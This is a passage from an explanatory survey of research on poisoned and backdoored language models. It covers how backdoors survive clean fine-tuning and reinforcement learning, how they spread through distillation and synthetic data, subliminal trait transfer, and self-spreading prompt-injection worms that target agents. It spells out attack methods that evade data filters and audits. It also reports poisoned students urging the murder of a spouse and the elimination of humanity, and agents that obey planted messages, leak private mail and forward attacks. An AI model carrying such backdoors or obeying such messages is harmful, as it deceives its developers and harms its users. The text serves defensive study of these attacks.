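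Developers commonly mix old data into new training to protect a model's existing skills, but this can also preserve a backdoor tied to one of those skills. In one test, Cui and colleagues took a model with the better-aligned backdoor and fine-tuned it on mathematics and programming. Its accuracy on film reviews dropped to 81% and the attack success rate to 67%. When they mixed clean film reviews into the same training, accuracy was 88% and the attack worked every time.

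### Reinforcement learning on completed tasks

Many agents are now trained by reinforcement learning on practical tasks, with a program that checks whether each attempt succeeded. If the tasks never contain the trigger, the planted behaviour never appears and so is never penalised. Even when the trigger does appear, the reward may fail to discourage the behaviour. An agent that changes a customer's booking and also leaks the customer's details scores 1 for completing the task, as does an agent that only changes the booking, so the reward does not favour the honest agent.

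Boisvert and colleagues took a poisoned customer-service agent with 7 billion parameters and trained it further on 200 clean tasks, three times over, rewarding only task completion. Its success on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%, so anyone monitoring only task performance would have seen just the improvement.

The coding agents show the same pattern. Clean fine-tuning had cut their attack success rates to 8%, 20% and 7%, and after 150 steps of reinforcement learning the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so a change of one percentage point is a single input. When Zhan and colleagues placed the trigger as early as possible in the task, the rate for the largest agent rose from 6% to 12%, and they could not establish why. That agent was not representative of a useful product, because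 planting the backdoor had cut its success on standard repair tasks from 33.7% to 6.7%, and the later training did not restore it. A developer who tested the model before adopting it could have noticed the loss.

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) found that a short phase of reinforcement learning on models with 4 and 9 billion parameters restored most or all of the coding performance lost to poisoning but left the backdoor in place. However, in the paper's scenario the attacker ran that training.

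Hu and colleagues tracked the effects of poisoned pretraining data through fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. In their largest model, an attack triggered by ordinary text succeeded on 92.0% of tasks after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With a rare string as the trigger, the rates were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. The success rate was low straight after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. Testing the pretrained model in that format would therefore have given little warning of the backdoor, which became usable once clean fine-tuning taught the model the format.

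The ordinary-text trigger worked much better in larger models. In the middle-sized model, with 1.7 billion parameters, it reached 51.9% after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training, but their figures cannot distinguish this from the larger models having learned the association more firmly in the first place. Elsewhere the effect of size is inconsistent. The rare-token backdoor lost more of its effect in the 1.5-billion-parameter model than in the 0.5-billion one. The coding agents showed no steady trend between 3 and 30 billion parameters, and all of these models are much smaller than the leading ones.

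A backdoor that has mostly faded can still matter in an agent that works unattended. If the attack succeeds 8% of the time and each encounter with the trigger is independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 20 encounters is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81%. A developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure this remaining risk, and so needs separate methods for detecting backdoors to confirm that clean training has worked.

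## How corrupted content reaches models trained on another model's output

To train a student model on synthetic data, developers often collect questions, have a teacher model answer them, and use the questions and answers as training examples. The teacher may carry undetected poison, since a planted behaviour can survive training on clean data and leave ordinary test scores unchanged. The poison usually has to appear in the teacher's answers to reach the student, although a student can also pick up some traits from text that never mentions them. Whether the poison appears in the answers depends largely on which questions the developers ask.

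### Most questions never touch the poisoned subject

In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on data that was 2% poisoned, then had it generate synthetic data by answering clean questions. Most of the backdoors worked well when the researchers tested the model directly, but almost none of the poison reached the synthetic data. They reported that the infection rate, the share of generated answers containing the planted content, was usually below 0.1%. Some results were higher, up to 1.10% for a false value of the mathematical constant e.

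A simple formula shows why the rate is so low:

infection rate = a × s + (1 − a) × u

The infection rate, or the share of the teacher's answers that contain the planted content, is as + (1 − a)u, where a is the share of questions that touch the poisoned subject, s is the share of answers to those questions that contain the planted content, and u is the share of other answers that do. Ordinary poisoning raises s and leaves u close to zero. Liang and colleagues searched more than 4.3 million questions from public training sets and found that at most 0.24% concerned the subjects they had poisoned. Even if the teacher gave the planted answer every time, the infection rate would be 0.0024 × 1, or 0.24%. From these counts, they argue that poisoning 40% of the teacher's data would do no better, because the attacker does not choose the questions.

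A low share can still be a large number of examples. In a million synthetic answers, 0.1% is 1,000, and the experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share. The value of *a* also depends on the student's purpose. A developer building a shopping assistant would ask the teacher mostly about products, so a false claim about a wristband would come up far more often than in a general set of questions. A backdoor with a rare trigger would not show up more often, because ordinary questions about products don't contain the trigger either.

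### Planted sentences in answers to unrelated questions

Liang and colleagues designed an attack that raises u instead. It places the planted sentence inside otherwise normal answers about other subjects, so the teacher learns to produce the sentence whatever the question is. One poisoned example is a travel plan for Africa that contains a hostile remark about a politician. The attack also selects where the sentence goes, and in some versions a language model writes connecting text around it.

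With the same 2% of the teacher's data poisoned, the most infectious version put the hostile remark into 85.6% of the synthetic answers, a recommendation of one technology company into 87.8%, and the false value of e into 62.4%. This made the student's data 31 to 44 times as heavily poisoned as the teacher's. With ordinary poisoned questions and answers, the corresponding rates were 0.20%, 0.06% and 0.22%. Versions with connecting text read more naturally but spread less, with infection rates of 14.5% to 58.0%.

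The new method often weakened the planted behaviour in the teacher itself. In one test with the older method, a backdoor that made the teacher refuse requests had an attack success rate of 100% and an infection rate of 0.02%. The new method raised the infection rate to 56.9% but cut the success rate to 58.3%. When the researchers split the poison evenly between the two methods, the teacher's success rate returned to 100% and the infection rate was 78.7%.

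Students trained on the infected data had success rates similar to their poisoned teachers'. Liang and colleagues then repeated the process for five generations, fine-tuning each model on the previous one's output. Ordinary poison lost much of its effect after the first generation, while the embedded poison kept its effect and sometimes grew stronger. The questions came from different parts of the same datasets as the poisoned examples, so a developer using very different questions might see less spread.

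The infection rate also overstates how much falsehood the student learns. In one synthetic answer, the teacher wrote that e is 3.14 and immediately added that this is the value of π. The answer counts as infected, but a student trained on it also sees the correction. Heavy infection is also easy to notice. At an infection rate of 14.5%, a developer who read ten random answers would have a 79% chance of finding the planted sentence (1 − 0.855¹⁰).

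### A student more biased than its teacher

An attacker who knows what kinds of questions the student will train on can poison those subjects directly. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) studied such an attacker, who might be a contractor writing a few of the examples used to fine-tune the teacher. The attacker has no access to the student's training but can sample from the pool of questions it draws on.

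The teacher was a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 10,000 examples from 20 tasks. The student had 2 billion parameters and was trained on the teacher's answers to 5,000 questions from ten other tasks. The poisoned examples contained useful answers that also advertised an invented company. The targeted attack used 25 poisoned examples (0.25% of the teacher's data), all from one task, summarising product reviews. The untargeted attack used 50 (0.5%), spread across many tasks. The table shows the share of answers that contained the advertising, averaged over three runs.

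| Attack | Questions in the test | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, 25 examples | Product review summaries | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| Targeted, 25 examples | Other tasks | 0% | 0% |
| Untargeted, 50 examples | Tasks the student trained on | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| Untargeted, 50 examples | Tasks neither model trained on | 5.6% | 33.4% |

On the tasks the attacker targeted, the difference between teacher and student is within the variation between runs. But the student was also more biased than the teacher in other pairs of models and with other kinds of bias. When a Qwen2 model with 7 billion parameters learned from the Gemma teacher, the rate of bias on targeted tasks rose from 55.6% in the teacher to 74.6% in the student. The share of answers with phishing links rose from 82.8% to 92.2%, and the share of recipe summaries with unrequested suggestions of meat dishes rose from 46.8% to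 72.4%. On unfamiliar tasks, the increase is much too large to be due to chance. In one pair, the student's rate was 29 times the teacher's, partly because the teacher's rate was only 1.6%.

A likely reason is that the teacher produces many more poisoned examples than the attacker supplied. If it advertised in 69.4% of its answers to the student's 500 review questions, the attacker's 25 examples led to about 347 in the student's training data. In the untargeted attack, 50 examples led to about 3,460. The teacher's training data contained almost no advertising, so the teacher learned to advertise only in certain cases. More than two-thirds of the student's examples contained advertising, across ten tasks, which would teach the student to advertise almost anywhere. Chaudhari and colleagues did not run an experiment that isolates this cause.

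The way the models generated text may also contribute to the gap between student and teacher. In the main experiments, each model always chose the most probable next token, so a student that had learned a 70% chance of advertising could advertise nearly every time. When the models chose tokens partly at random, the gap shrank from 10.2 percentage points to 4.6 with one method and 8.0 with another. Some gap remained, so this can be only part of the explanation.

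A student that started from a pretrained model advertised on 50.6% of unfamiliar tasks, compared with 36.6% for one that started from a model already trained to follow instructions. Both the poisoned teachers and the poisoned students scored about as well as clean models on general knowledge tests, so those tests would not have revealed the bias. The poisoned examples are also hard to filter out because they read like ordinary helpful answers.

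### Backdoors and the words in the student's questions

A student model has little chance to learn a backdoor if the trigger never appears in the questions it is trained on. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested six Llama 2 teachers with backdoors that made them answer harmful requests. They distilled each teacher into a clean Llama 2 model using Alpaca, a popular set of instructions. With the trigger present, the teachers gave harmful answers to between 10% and 93% of requests, but no student exceeded 6%. The triggers were mostly rare strings, which occurred in about 1% of the instructions or not at all.

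De Muri and colleagues then built triggers from several common words that often appear separately in such instructions but seldom together. They used a form of distillation in which the student imitates both the teacher's text and the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. A single trigger word slightly raises the teacher's probability of misbehaving, usually too little to change what it writes. The student copies these small shifts across thousands of examples and learns to associate the words with the behaviour. Its attack success rate reached about 60%, and transfer was stronger when more of the instructions contained at least one trigger word. Reading the teacher's answers would reveal little, because the instructions hardly ever contain the full trigger.

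The success rate alone can exaggerate how much of the backdoor has transferred. A Qwen2.5 student gave harmful answers to 63.3% of requests with the trigger, but also to 45.3% without it. A Mistral student of a Llama 2 teacher gave harmful answers about 21% of the time with or without the trigger, so distillation had weakened its safety training in general and the trigger had no added effect. The trigger made a much larger difference with another backdoor, which made the model switch to French. Three students answered in French 49.7% to 68.6% of the time with the trigger and at most 3.3% of the time without it.

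An attacker may also be able to put the trigger into the student's questions, for example by posting prompts where developers collect them. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested teachers that refused any request containing a rare two-letter string. Each teacher was distilled into a smaller student with 3,000 questions. When none of the questions contained the string, the backdoor did not transfer. In a Qwen student with 0.5 billion parameters, including the string in 60 questions had almost no effect, but including it in 150 made the student refuse 95% of requests ending in the string. Because the total stayed at 3,000, the experiment cannot show whether the number of triggered questions or their share made the difference.

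Llama and Gemma students with 1 billion parameters learned the backdoor about as well without a poisoned teacher, from human-written answers plus 150 examples that paired the trigger with a refusal. A developer who had checked only the teacher would have missed the danger. The Qwen student learned the backdoor from those 150 examples when the clean answers came from the teacher, but not when people wrote them. This may be because text from a related model is easier to learn and leaves the student more capacity to learn the unusual examples.

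A student's backdoor can also behave differently from its teacher's. The Gemma teachers refused 44–89% of requests even when the string was in the middle. Their students refused only 10–14% of such requests, but 85–88% when the string came at the end, where it had appeared in the students' training data. A developer who knew the trigger but tested it only in the middle of requests could wrongly conclude that distillation had nearly removed the backdoor.

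### Errors that build up without an attacker

A teacher model's accidental errors also enter the student's training data, and the student may later become a teacher itself. Models trained on the output of earlier models can lose quality or variety, which is called model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) brought wide attention to the problem. It reported that indiscriminate training on generated content causes irreversible defects.

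The effect appears even when the "model" is only a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Draw 100 numbers from it, and fit a new curve to them by calculating their mean m and their variance:

v = ((x₁ − m)² + (x₂ − m)² + … + (x₁₀₀ − m)²) ÷ 100

Each generation then discards the old numbers and fits a new curve to 100 numbers drawn from the previous curve. These numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the previous curve's mean, so the fitted variance v is on average only 99/100 of the previous curve's variance. After t generations the expected variance is 0.99ᵗ times the original, which is about 0.37 times the original after 100 generations.

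Rare values are affected most. About 1 number in 370 lies more than 3 from the mean on the original curve, compared with fewer than 1 in a million on a curve with a variance of 0.37. In a language model, the equivalent of these rare values would be obscure facts and unusual ways of writing.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 keeps the expected variance at 1, but the variance in any single chain of models still tends to shrink. Each refit multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves it at 99% of where it started. In a typical chain, the variance falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 generations, while a few chains with unusually large variances keep the average at 1. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the single chain is the right thing to measure, since developers can't afford to train many chains and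 average them.

The mean also drifts. With the corrected formula, each refit adds 0.01 to the expected squared distance between the fitted mean and the true mean, for a total of 1 after 100 generations. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that this drift, not the loss of variance, makes the average error in the example grow without limit. The drift is also more like a false belief than the loss of variance is, because each generation inherits a chance error and is fitted as if it were true.

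The bell curve example shows only the error from small samples. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also lists error from the limits of what a model can represent and from imperfections in how it learns. Even so, language models can deteriorate less than the example suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an early experiment in which Shumailov's team started with a language model of 125 million parameters and fine-tuned each later model on the output of the one before. Perplexity on real text rose at first, then settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, but later generations produced some text that the original model would never have written.

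### Does keeping the original data prevent collapse?

The bell-curve example throws away all earlier data at every step, which developers have no reason to do. Suppose instead that each generation adds its 100 numbers to a growing pool and fits the next curve to the whole pool. At generation t, the newest batch is only 1/t of the pool, so its random error moves the mean only 1/t as far. If the variance stays near 1, the expected squared distance from the true mean is

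0.01 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

This sum never exceeds 0.0165, however many generations follow, but it reaches 1 after 100 generations if the old data is discarded. *Context Collapse* (2026) similarly proves that in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, the error grows without limit when new data replaces old but stays bounded on average when all the data is kept. Gerstgrasser and colleagues made this argument in 2024 in reply to earlier work on model collapse. A bounded error can still be larger than the error of a model trained only on real data.

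Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not, because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, but that the loss of rare material is a serious risk.

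Researchers also disagree about how much original data is enough. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites research in which mixing real and synthetic data failed to prevent collapse, and an argument that accumulating data only delays it. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the output of a diffusion model, a type often used to generate images, drifted steadily away from the real distribution even with 10% fresh real data in each round. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) attributes stability to the quality of the first model, the share of real data and the size of each training set. These results are compatible with the bounded error in linear regression, because adding a small fresh sample to each round is different from keeping all the data from earlier rounds. They do not establish a single safe proportion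 of real data for language models.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) extends the theory to networks of models that learn from one another. A model collapses if a chain of training data connects it to an unstable source, one whose estimates vary more and more widely. A model trained entirely on synthetic data can avoid collapse if its teacher is stable. But a stable teacher can still pass on a false claim, as it would if it recommended the invented wristband every time.

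Keeping the original data protects better against accidental errors than against deliberate poison. Accidental errors differ from one generation to the next and partly cancel out in a large pool, while a planted claim pushes every generation in the same direction. If the poisoned documents are in the original data, keeping that data exposes each new model to them again. The original data can weaken a planted claim only if it also contains enough true statements that contradict the claim.

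## Traits passed on through text that never mentions them

A student model can acquire a planted trait from its teacher even if developers delete every teacher answer that mentions it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a student model acquired a preference for owls from its teacher's lists of numbers. *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026.

### Owls and lists of numbers

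The researchers used a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, to tell a model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family that it loved owls. They had this teacher model produce three-digit numbers, removed any explicit reference to owls, and fine-tuned a student model on what remained. According to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, the student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. The method also worked with other animals and with trees, and when computer code or written reasoning replaced the numbers.

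Harmful behaviour also passed to students. The researchers trained some teachers to give harmful answers, then trained students on data from those teachers. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, one student proposed eliminating humanity. In another answer, a student advised a user who was fed up with her husband to murder him in his sleep.

To test whether certain numbers simply stand for owls, Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all the teacher's responses, which kept every number but destroyed their order and their link to the prompts. Transfer fell sharply, as Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) recount in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. Live Science reports that neither a model acting as a judge nor a model given examples in its context could find the trait in the data.

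The effect also depended on which models the researchers paired. Some OpenAI models could influence one another through their data, but the researchers found no effect in either direction between these models and Alibaba's Qwen. This suggested that the signal depends on something in the weights that related models share.

Asking a student only about owls can give a misleading picture of what it has learned. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) covers 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colours, and ranks answers by how much their log-probability rose during training. In 678 of 900 tests, another answer, often one closely related to the teacher's trait, rose more than the trait itself.

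### Why a shared starting point matters

A short calculation shows how imitation on an unrelated task can carry a trait. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, θ₀, and learning the trait then changes the teacher's weights by D, a list with one small number per weight. Let f(θ) be the model's outputs on some unrelated input. The Jacobian, J, is a table with one row per output and one column per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which that output changes as that weight increases. If D is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by

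f(θ₀ + D) − f(θ₀) ≈ JD

The student trains to reduce half the squared length of this difference. The gradient of that loss at θ₀ is −JᵀJD, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. A step of size η therefore changes the student's weights by

S = η JᵀJD

The inner product of S and D shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

D · S = η DᵀJᵀJD = η (JD) · (JD) = η‖JD‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input is about. The product is zero only when the teacher's change did not affect its outputs on that input.

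Suppose a model has two weights and one output, with J = (3, −1) and D = (0.2, 0.1). Then JD = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and with η = 0.1 the student's step is 0.1 × 0.5 × (3, −1) = (0.15, −0.05). The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the inner product of the two steps is still positive, at 0.03 − 0.005 = 0.025. If D was a single small step that made the teacher more likely to answer "owl", then to a first approximation the student's step also makes the student more likely to answer "owl".

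The calculation fails when the models start from different weights. The gap between their outputs then includes every other difference between them, so the result is no longer a squared length and can have either sign.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive a similar result for a network that classifies handwritten digits and has spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify the digits, and the student imitates only the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. With few spare outputs, J has few rows, so the student receives little information about D.

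This argument covers only one small training step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested longer training on the digit task. Students that had imitated three spare outputs classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The gradients for imitation and for digit recognition pointed in compatible directions on 78% of steps, with an average agreement of only 0.0075 on a scale from −1 to 1. This weak but persistent agreement was enough to teach the task. When the researchers removed the shared component, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student imitated the spare outputs as well as before.

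The owl experiment also differs from this idealised case in that the system prompt does not change the teacher's weights, so D is zero, and the student learns from filtered samples of the teacher's text rather than its full outputs. The calculation shows why identical weights help, but it does not fully explain the owl result or prove that different models can't pass on traits.

### Transfer between different models

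Tang and colleagues tested whether traits can pass between models through text that never mentions them, using small models whose training histories they could compare. They fine-tuned teacher models to favour an animal, trained student models on numbers the teachers generated, and measured the probability each student gave to that animal. Control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median rise in probability among those students.

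| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

In the comparison between families, more than about 4% of students would seldom score above every control by chance. Transfer therefore doesn't require the teacher and student to share a starting point, although it is far stronger when they do. In Pythia, the largest effects between different models often came after long training that had also damaged the student's general language ability, so they may overstate the danger in ordinary use.

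These experiments also complicate the result of the shuffling test. Tang and colleagues drew new numbers at random, matching only the biased teacher's frequency for each number. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer within a model in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. The frequency of particular numbers accounts for much of the transfer in some models, while their arrangement seems to matter more in others.

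Tang and colleagues also had students write their own text and learn from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The training text never mentioned bears, but the probabilities included the word "bear" and others like it. Removing animal names from the probabilities used in training sharply reduced the transfer. A developer who checked only the text would miss this part of the signal.

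### Phantom Transfer

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, used ordinary questions and answers instead of lists of numbers, which are an unusual kind of training data. They had Google's Gemma 3 or OpenAI's GPT-4.1 concisely answer the 52,000 instructions in the Alpaca collection. A system prompt told the teacher model to favour Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom.

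The team then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, such as "Parliament" for the United Kingdom. They told a second model about the attack, had it rate each remaining answer three times, and discarded any answer in which the model detected even slight favour towards the target. One answer that passed both filters defined an API, a way for programs to communicate, as "A software intermediary."

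The researchers fine-tuned students on these answers and asked them 50 questions of the form "Name your favourite…". Students trained on clean answers almost never named the targets. After training on Gemma 3's data with a random tenth removed as a control, GPT-4.1 named Reagan 80% of the time, Catholicism 64%, the United Kingdom 50% and Stalin 33%. GPT-4.1 failed to produce effective pro-Stalin data itself, possibly because its safety training made it resist the role.

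In a further test with 20,000 examples from Gemma 3, the attack success rate for Reagan was 96% in Qwen3-14B and 74% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 6% in Gemma-4-12B. For Catholicism, the rates were 12%, 40% and 38%, respectively. Gemma-4-12B's low rate for Reagan shows that transfer can be weak even when the student belongs to the teacher's model family. In tests with 30 public figures as targets, the strength of the effect also varied widely, though support rose for more of the targets in larger students.

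The success of this attack, unlike that of the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied, depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. In giving Gemma 3 a preference for Catholicism, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. This is probably because the attack has no trigger, so clean answers to ordinary questions push the student back towards neutral wording.

This makes the attack poorly suited to someone who can add only a few documents to a huge collection. The main experiments used entirely poisoned data, which is more realistic when the attacker supplies a whole synthetic dataset or controls the teacher. Students trained on 5,000 answers to open-ended prompts named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% of the time for moderately open-ended prompts. An open-ended prompt, such as a request for a story, gives the teacher more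 choice of wording than an arithmetic problem does.

Draganov and colleagues also built a version with a trigger, in which students favoured Catholicism mainly when a question mentioned Reagan. The basic attack survived all 11 data defences they tried, and audits of the trained models detected it only sometimes.

### What carries the signal?

Researchers have proposed several explanations, some of which address different parts of the problem. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from a regularity in language models called log-linearity. Let r be a response, p the user's prompt and s the system prompt. The logarithm of the response's probability is then approximately an inner product of two lists of numbers:

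log Pr(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

The list φ(s) represents the system prompt, and ψ(p, r) represents the prompt and response together. About 10,000 numbers in each list give a good approximation. Subtracting the same expression with no system prompt shows how far an instruction to love owls changes the probability of any response:

log Pr(r | p, s) − log Pr(r | p) ≈ v · ψ(p, r)

Here v is φ(s) minus the φ for an empty system prompt. A list of numbers has no obvious connection with owls, but its value of v · ψ is seldom exactly zero. Lists from the owl-loving teacher tend to have slightly positive values, because the system prompt made those lists more likely. Fine-tuning adds these small effects together. If the values average 0.05 and vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, reading a single example would reveal almost nothing, but 10,000 examples add up to about 500, with a standard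 deviation of only about 100.

Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this idea without having a teacher write any data. They scored each pair of preferred and rejected answers in an ordinary dataset by how much a chosen system prompt made a model favour the preferred answer, then trained students on the highest-scoring pairs. With a system prompt to reply in Spanish, the student replied in Spanish although the data contained no Spanish. The method also produced animal preferences and an "evil ruler" persona, and it worked across model families.

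Transfer between families makes sense if different models represent the same exchange in similar ways. Syla and Li (2026) state this as an assumption of the theory in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. The assumption fits Phantom Transfer well, but it does not by itself explain why traits transfer so weakly between models through lists of numbers. Models' representations may be more similar for natural sentences than for arbitrary numbers. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) changed models' favourite animals without a biased teacher, by training on random numbers and leaving selected ones out of the loss. The most effective numbers differed even between models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds.

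*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for transfer within one model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model towards some behaviour when added to the activations. Blank and colleagues calculated one by taking the teacher's activations with a prompt such as "You love cats", subtracting its activations with a neutral prompt, and averaging the differences.

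When the researchers kept the prompt but removed this vector from the teacher's activations, the student no longer learned the trait from the teacher's numbers. When they added the vector without the prompt, the student did learn it. The student developed a similar vector during training, and cancelling that change removed more than half of the trait from its answers. This also explains how a prompted teacher can pass on a trait, since the prompt changes its activations even though its weights stay the same.

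According to Blank and colleagues, the vector has some effects related to cats and others specific to the model. Filtering removes mentions of cats but leaves the model-specific effects, which another copy of the same model can pick up but a different model usually cannot. In their experiments, the trait transferred only with a memory-saving form of fine-tuning and a particular class of training methods. Tang and colleagues found transfer without either restriction, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports the same when the teacher is steered directly.

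Steering vectors explain Phantom Transfer less well. Draganov and colleagues used a steering vector from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to generate data, then trained a larger Gemma 3 and an OLMo model on it. In most settings, fewer than 20% of answers named the target or something closely related. Blank and colleagues would expect weak transfer between different models. But this data was unfiltered and openly favoured the target, so its weak effect is puzzling under any explanation.

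Draganov and colleagues suggest instead that pretraining gives all models similar associations between subtle wording and particular subjects. Their filter caught one answer that listed "bin liners", a phrase more British than American, among things people forget for a party. Fainter cues of this kind may have passed the filter. The idea would explain why open-ended questions worked best and why models have the similarity that log-linearity assumes. Nobody has yet identified the cues responsible.

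All these explanations depend on something the student already represents. Blank and colleagues found that steering could not make one model favour raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and that training on numbers did not transfer those preferences either. Syla and Li describe the effect as amplifying tendencies a model already has, rather than sending it entirely new information. An invented wristband with no prior associations would therefore be a poor candidate for this route compared with a familiar brand.

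### Hidden biases in messages between agents

A similar signal can work through the context, without any training. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) arranged six agents in a chain, all running the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They first tried every three-digit number to find those that made the model more likely to name a particular animal, such as 613 for "lion". They then instructed the first agent to favour the number and spread that preference, and gave the other five ordinary instructions. The messages mentioned the number openly, but the team discarded the few conversations that named the animal.

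After each conversation, the researchers asked every agent for its favourite animal. The strongest number for "lion" made the first agent 1,386 times as likely to name a lion as an agent that had not been in any conversation. The last agent, five hops away, was 9.4 times as likely. These ratios are large because the starting rate was tiny. Since a rate cannot exceed 100%, the starting rate was at most 100 ÷ 1,386, or 0.07%, and the last agent named a lion in at most 0.7% of its answers.

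Talking about any number also changed the agents' answers, so conversations about random numbers are a fairer comparison. The table gives the rate at which agents named the animal after conversations about its linked numbers, divided by the rate after conversations about random numbers, averaged over ten linked numbers.

| Animal | First agent | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
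| Chimpanzee | 217.3 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Lion | 20.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Kangaroo | 5.6 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Panda | 6.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Elephant | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The bias generally weakened along the chain, although not at every hop. The difference from random numbers was statistically significant for six of the ten animals after three hops, and for three after five hops. Results were similar when replies also travelled back along the chain.

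A second experiment used a chain of three agents and 684 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The researchers chose the ten numbers that lowered the model's accuracy most, which they called deceitful, and the ten that left it highest, which they called truthful.

| Agent | Accuracy after deceitful numbers | Accuracy after truthful numbers |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 70.8% | 71.8% |
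| 1 hop | 73.2% | 73.8% |
| 2 hops | 73.8% | 74.2% |

The differences are statistically significant but small. At two hops, the difference of 0.4 percentage points amounts to about three questions. The model scored 78.7% with a neutral prompt and no conversation, so most of the loss came from the conversation, whichever kind of number the agents discussed. An explicit instruction to behave badly lowered accuracy much more, to 63.4%.

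The attack also has practical limits. In these experiments the attacker controlled the first agent's system prompt, and Weckbecker and colleagues only suspect that an ordinary message could have the same effect. The link between a number and an animal varies from model to model, so 613 could pass along a whole chain of agents running different models but make only some of them more likely to name a lion.

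## Messages that instruct the receiving agent to pass them on

The bias towards lions in the experiment by Weckbecker and colleagues faded along the chain, probably in part because only the first agent was instructed to spread anything. A message can also include an instruction to pass it on, so that each agent that obeys gives the next one the same instruction.

### From reading the message to sending it on

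Suppose a message praises the invented wristband and asks every reader to save the text and share it with other agents. A full cycle has five steps:

1. The agent's software places the message in the model's context, often without the user opening anything.
2. The model treats the text as an instruction, or finds it persuasive enough to adopt.
3. The agent saves the text in a file that it will read again in later sessions.
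4. The agent does what the text asks, such as recommending the wristband to its user. Security researchers call this part of the message the payload.
5. The agent sends the text, including the request to share it, to another agent.

An agent can skip the third step if it forwards the message before its session ends. An agent that carries out the payload but doesn't forward the message may still harm its user, but the message spreads no further along that chain.

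*AgentWorm* (2026) tested a self-spreading attack on a controlled copy of OpenClaw, an open-source platform with over 40,000 active agents. A single message made an agent write the attack into its main configuration, run the payload at every restart and send the attack to each new agent it encountered. Across five models, three routes of infection and three payloads, 63% of the attacks succeeded.

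### Morris II and Prompt Infection

Two experiments from 2024 showed that such cycles were possible. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built a worm called Morris II, named after a program that spread across the internet in 1988. Its main target was an email assistant that stores incoming mail and retrieves old messages when it drafts a reply. If the assistant retrieves the attacker's email, it copies the malicious instructions into the reply, along with private details from other messages. The recipient's assistant stores that reply, and the cycle starts again.

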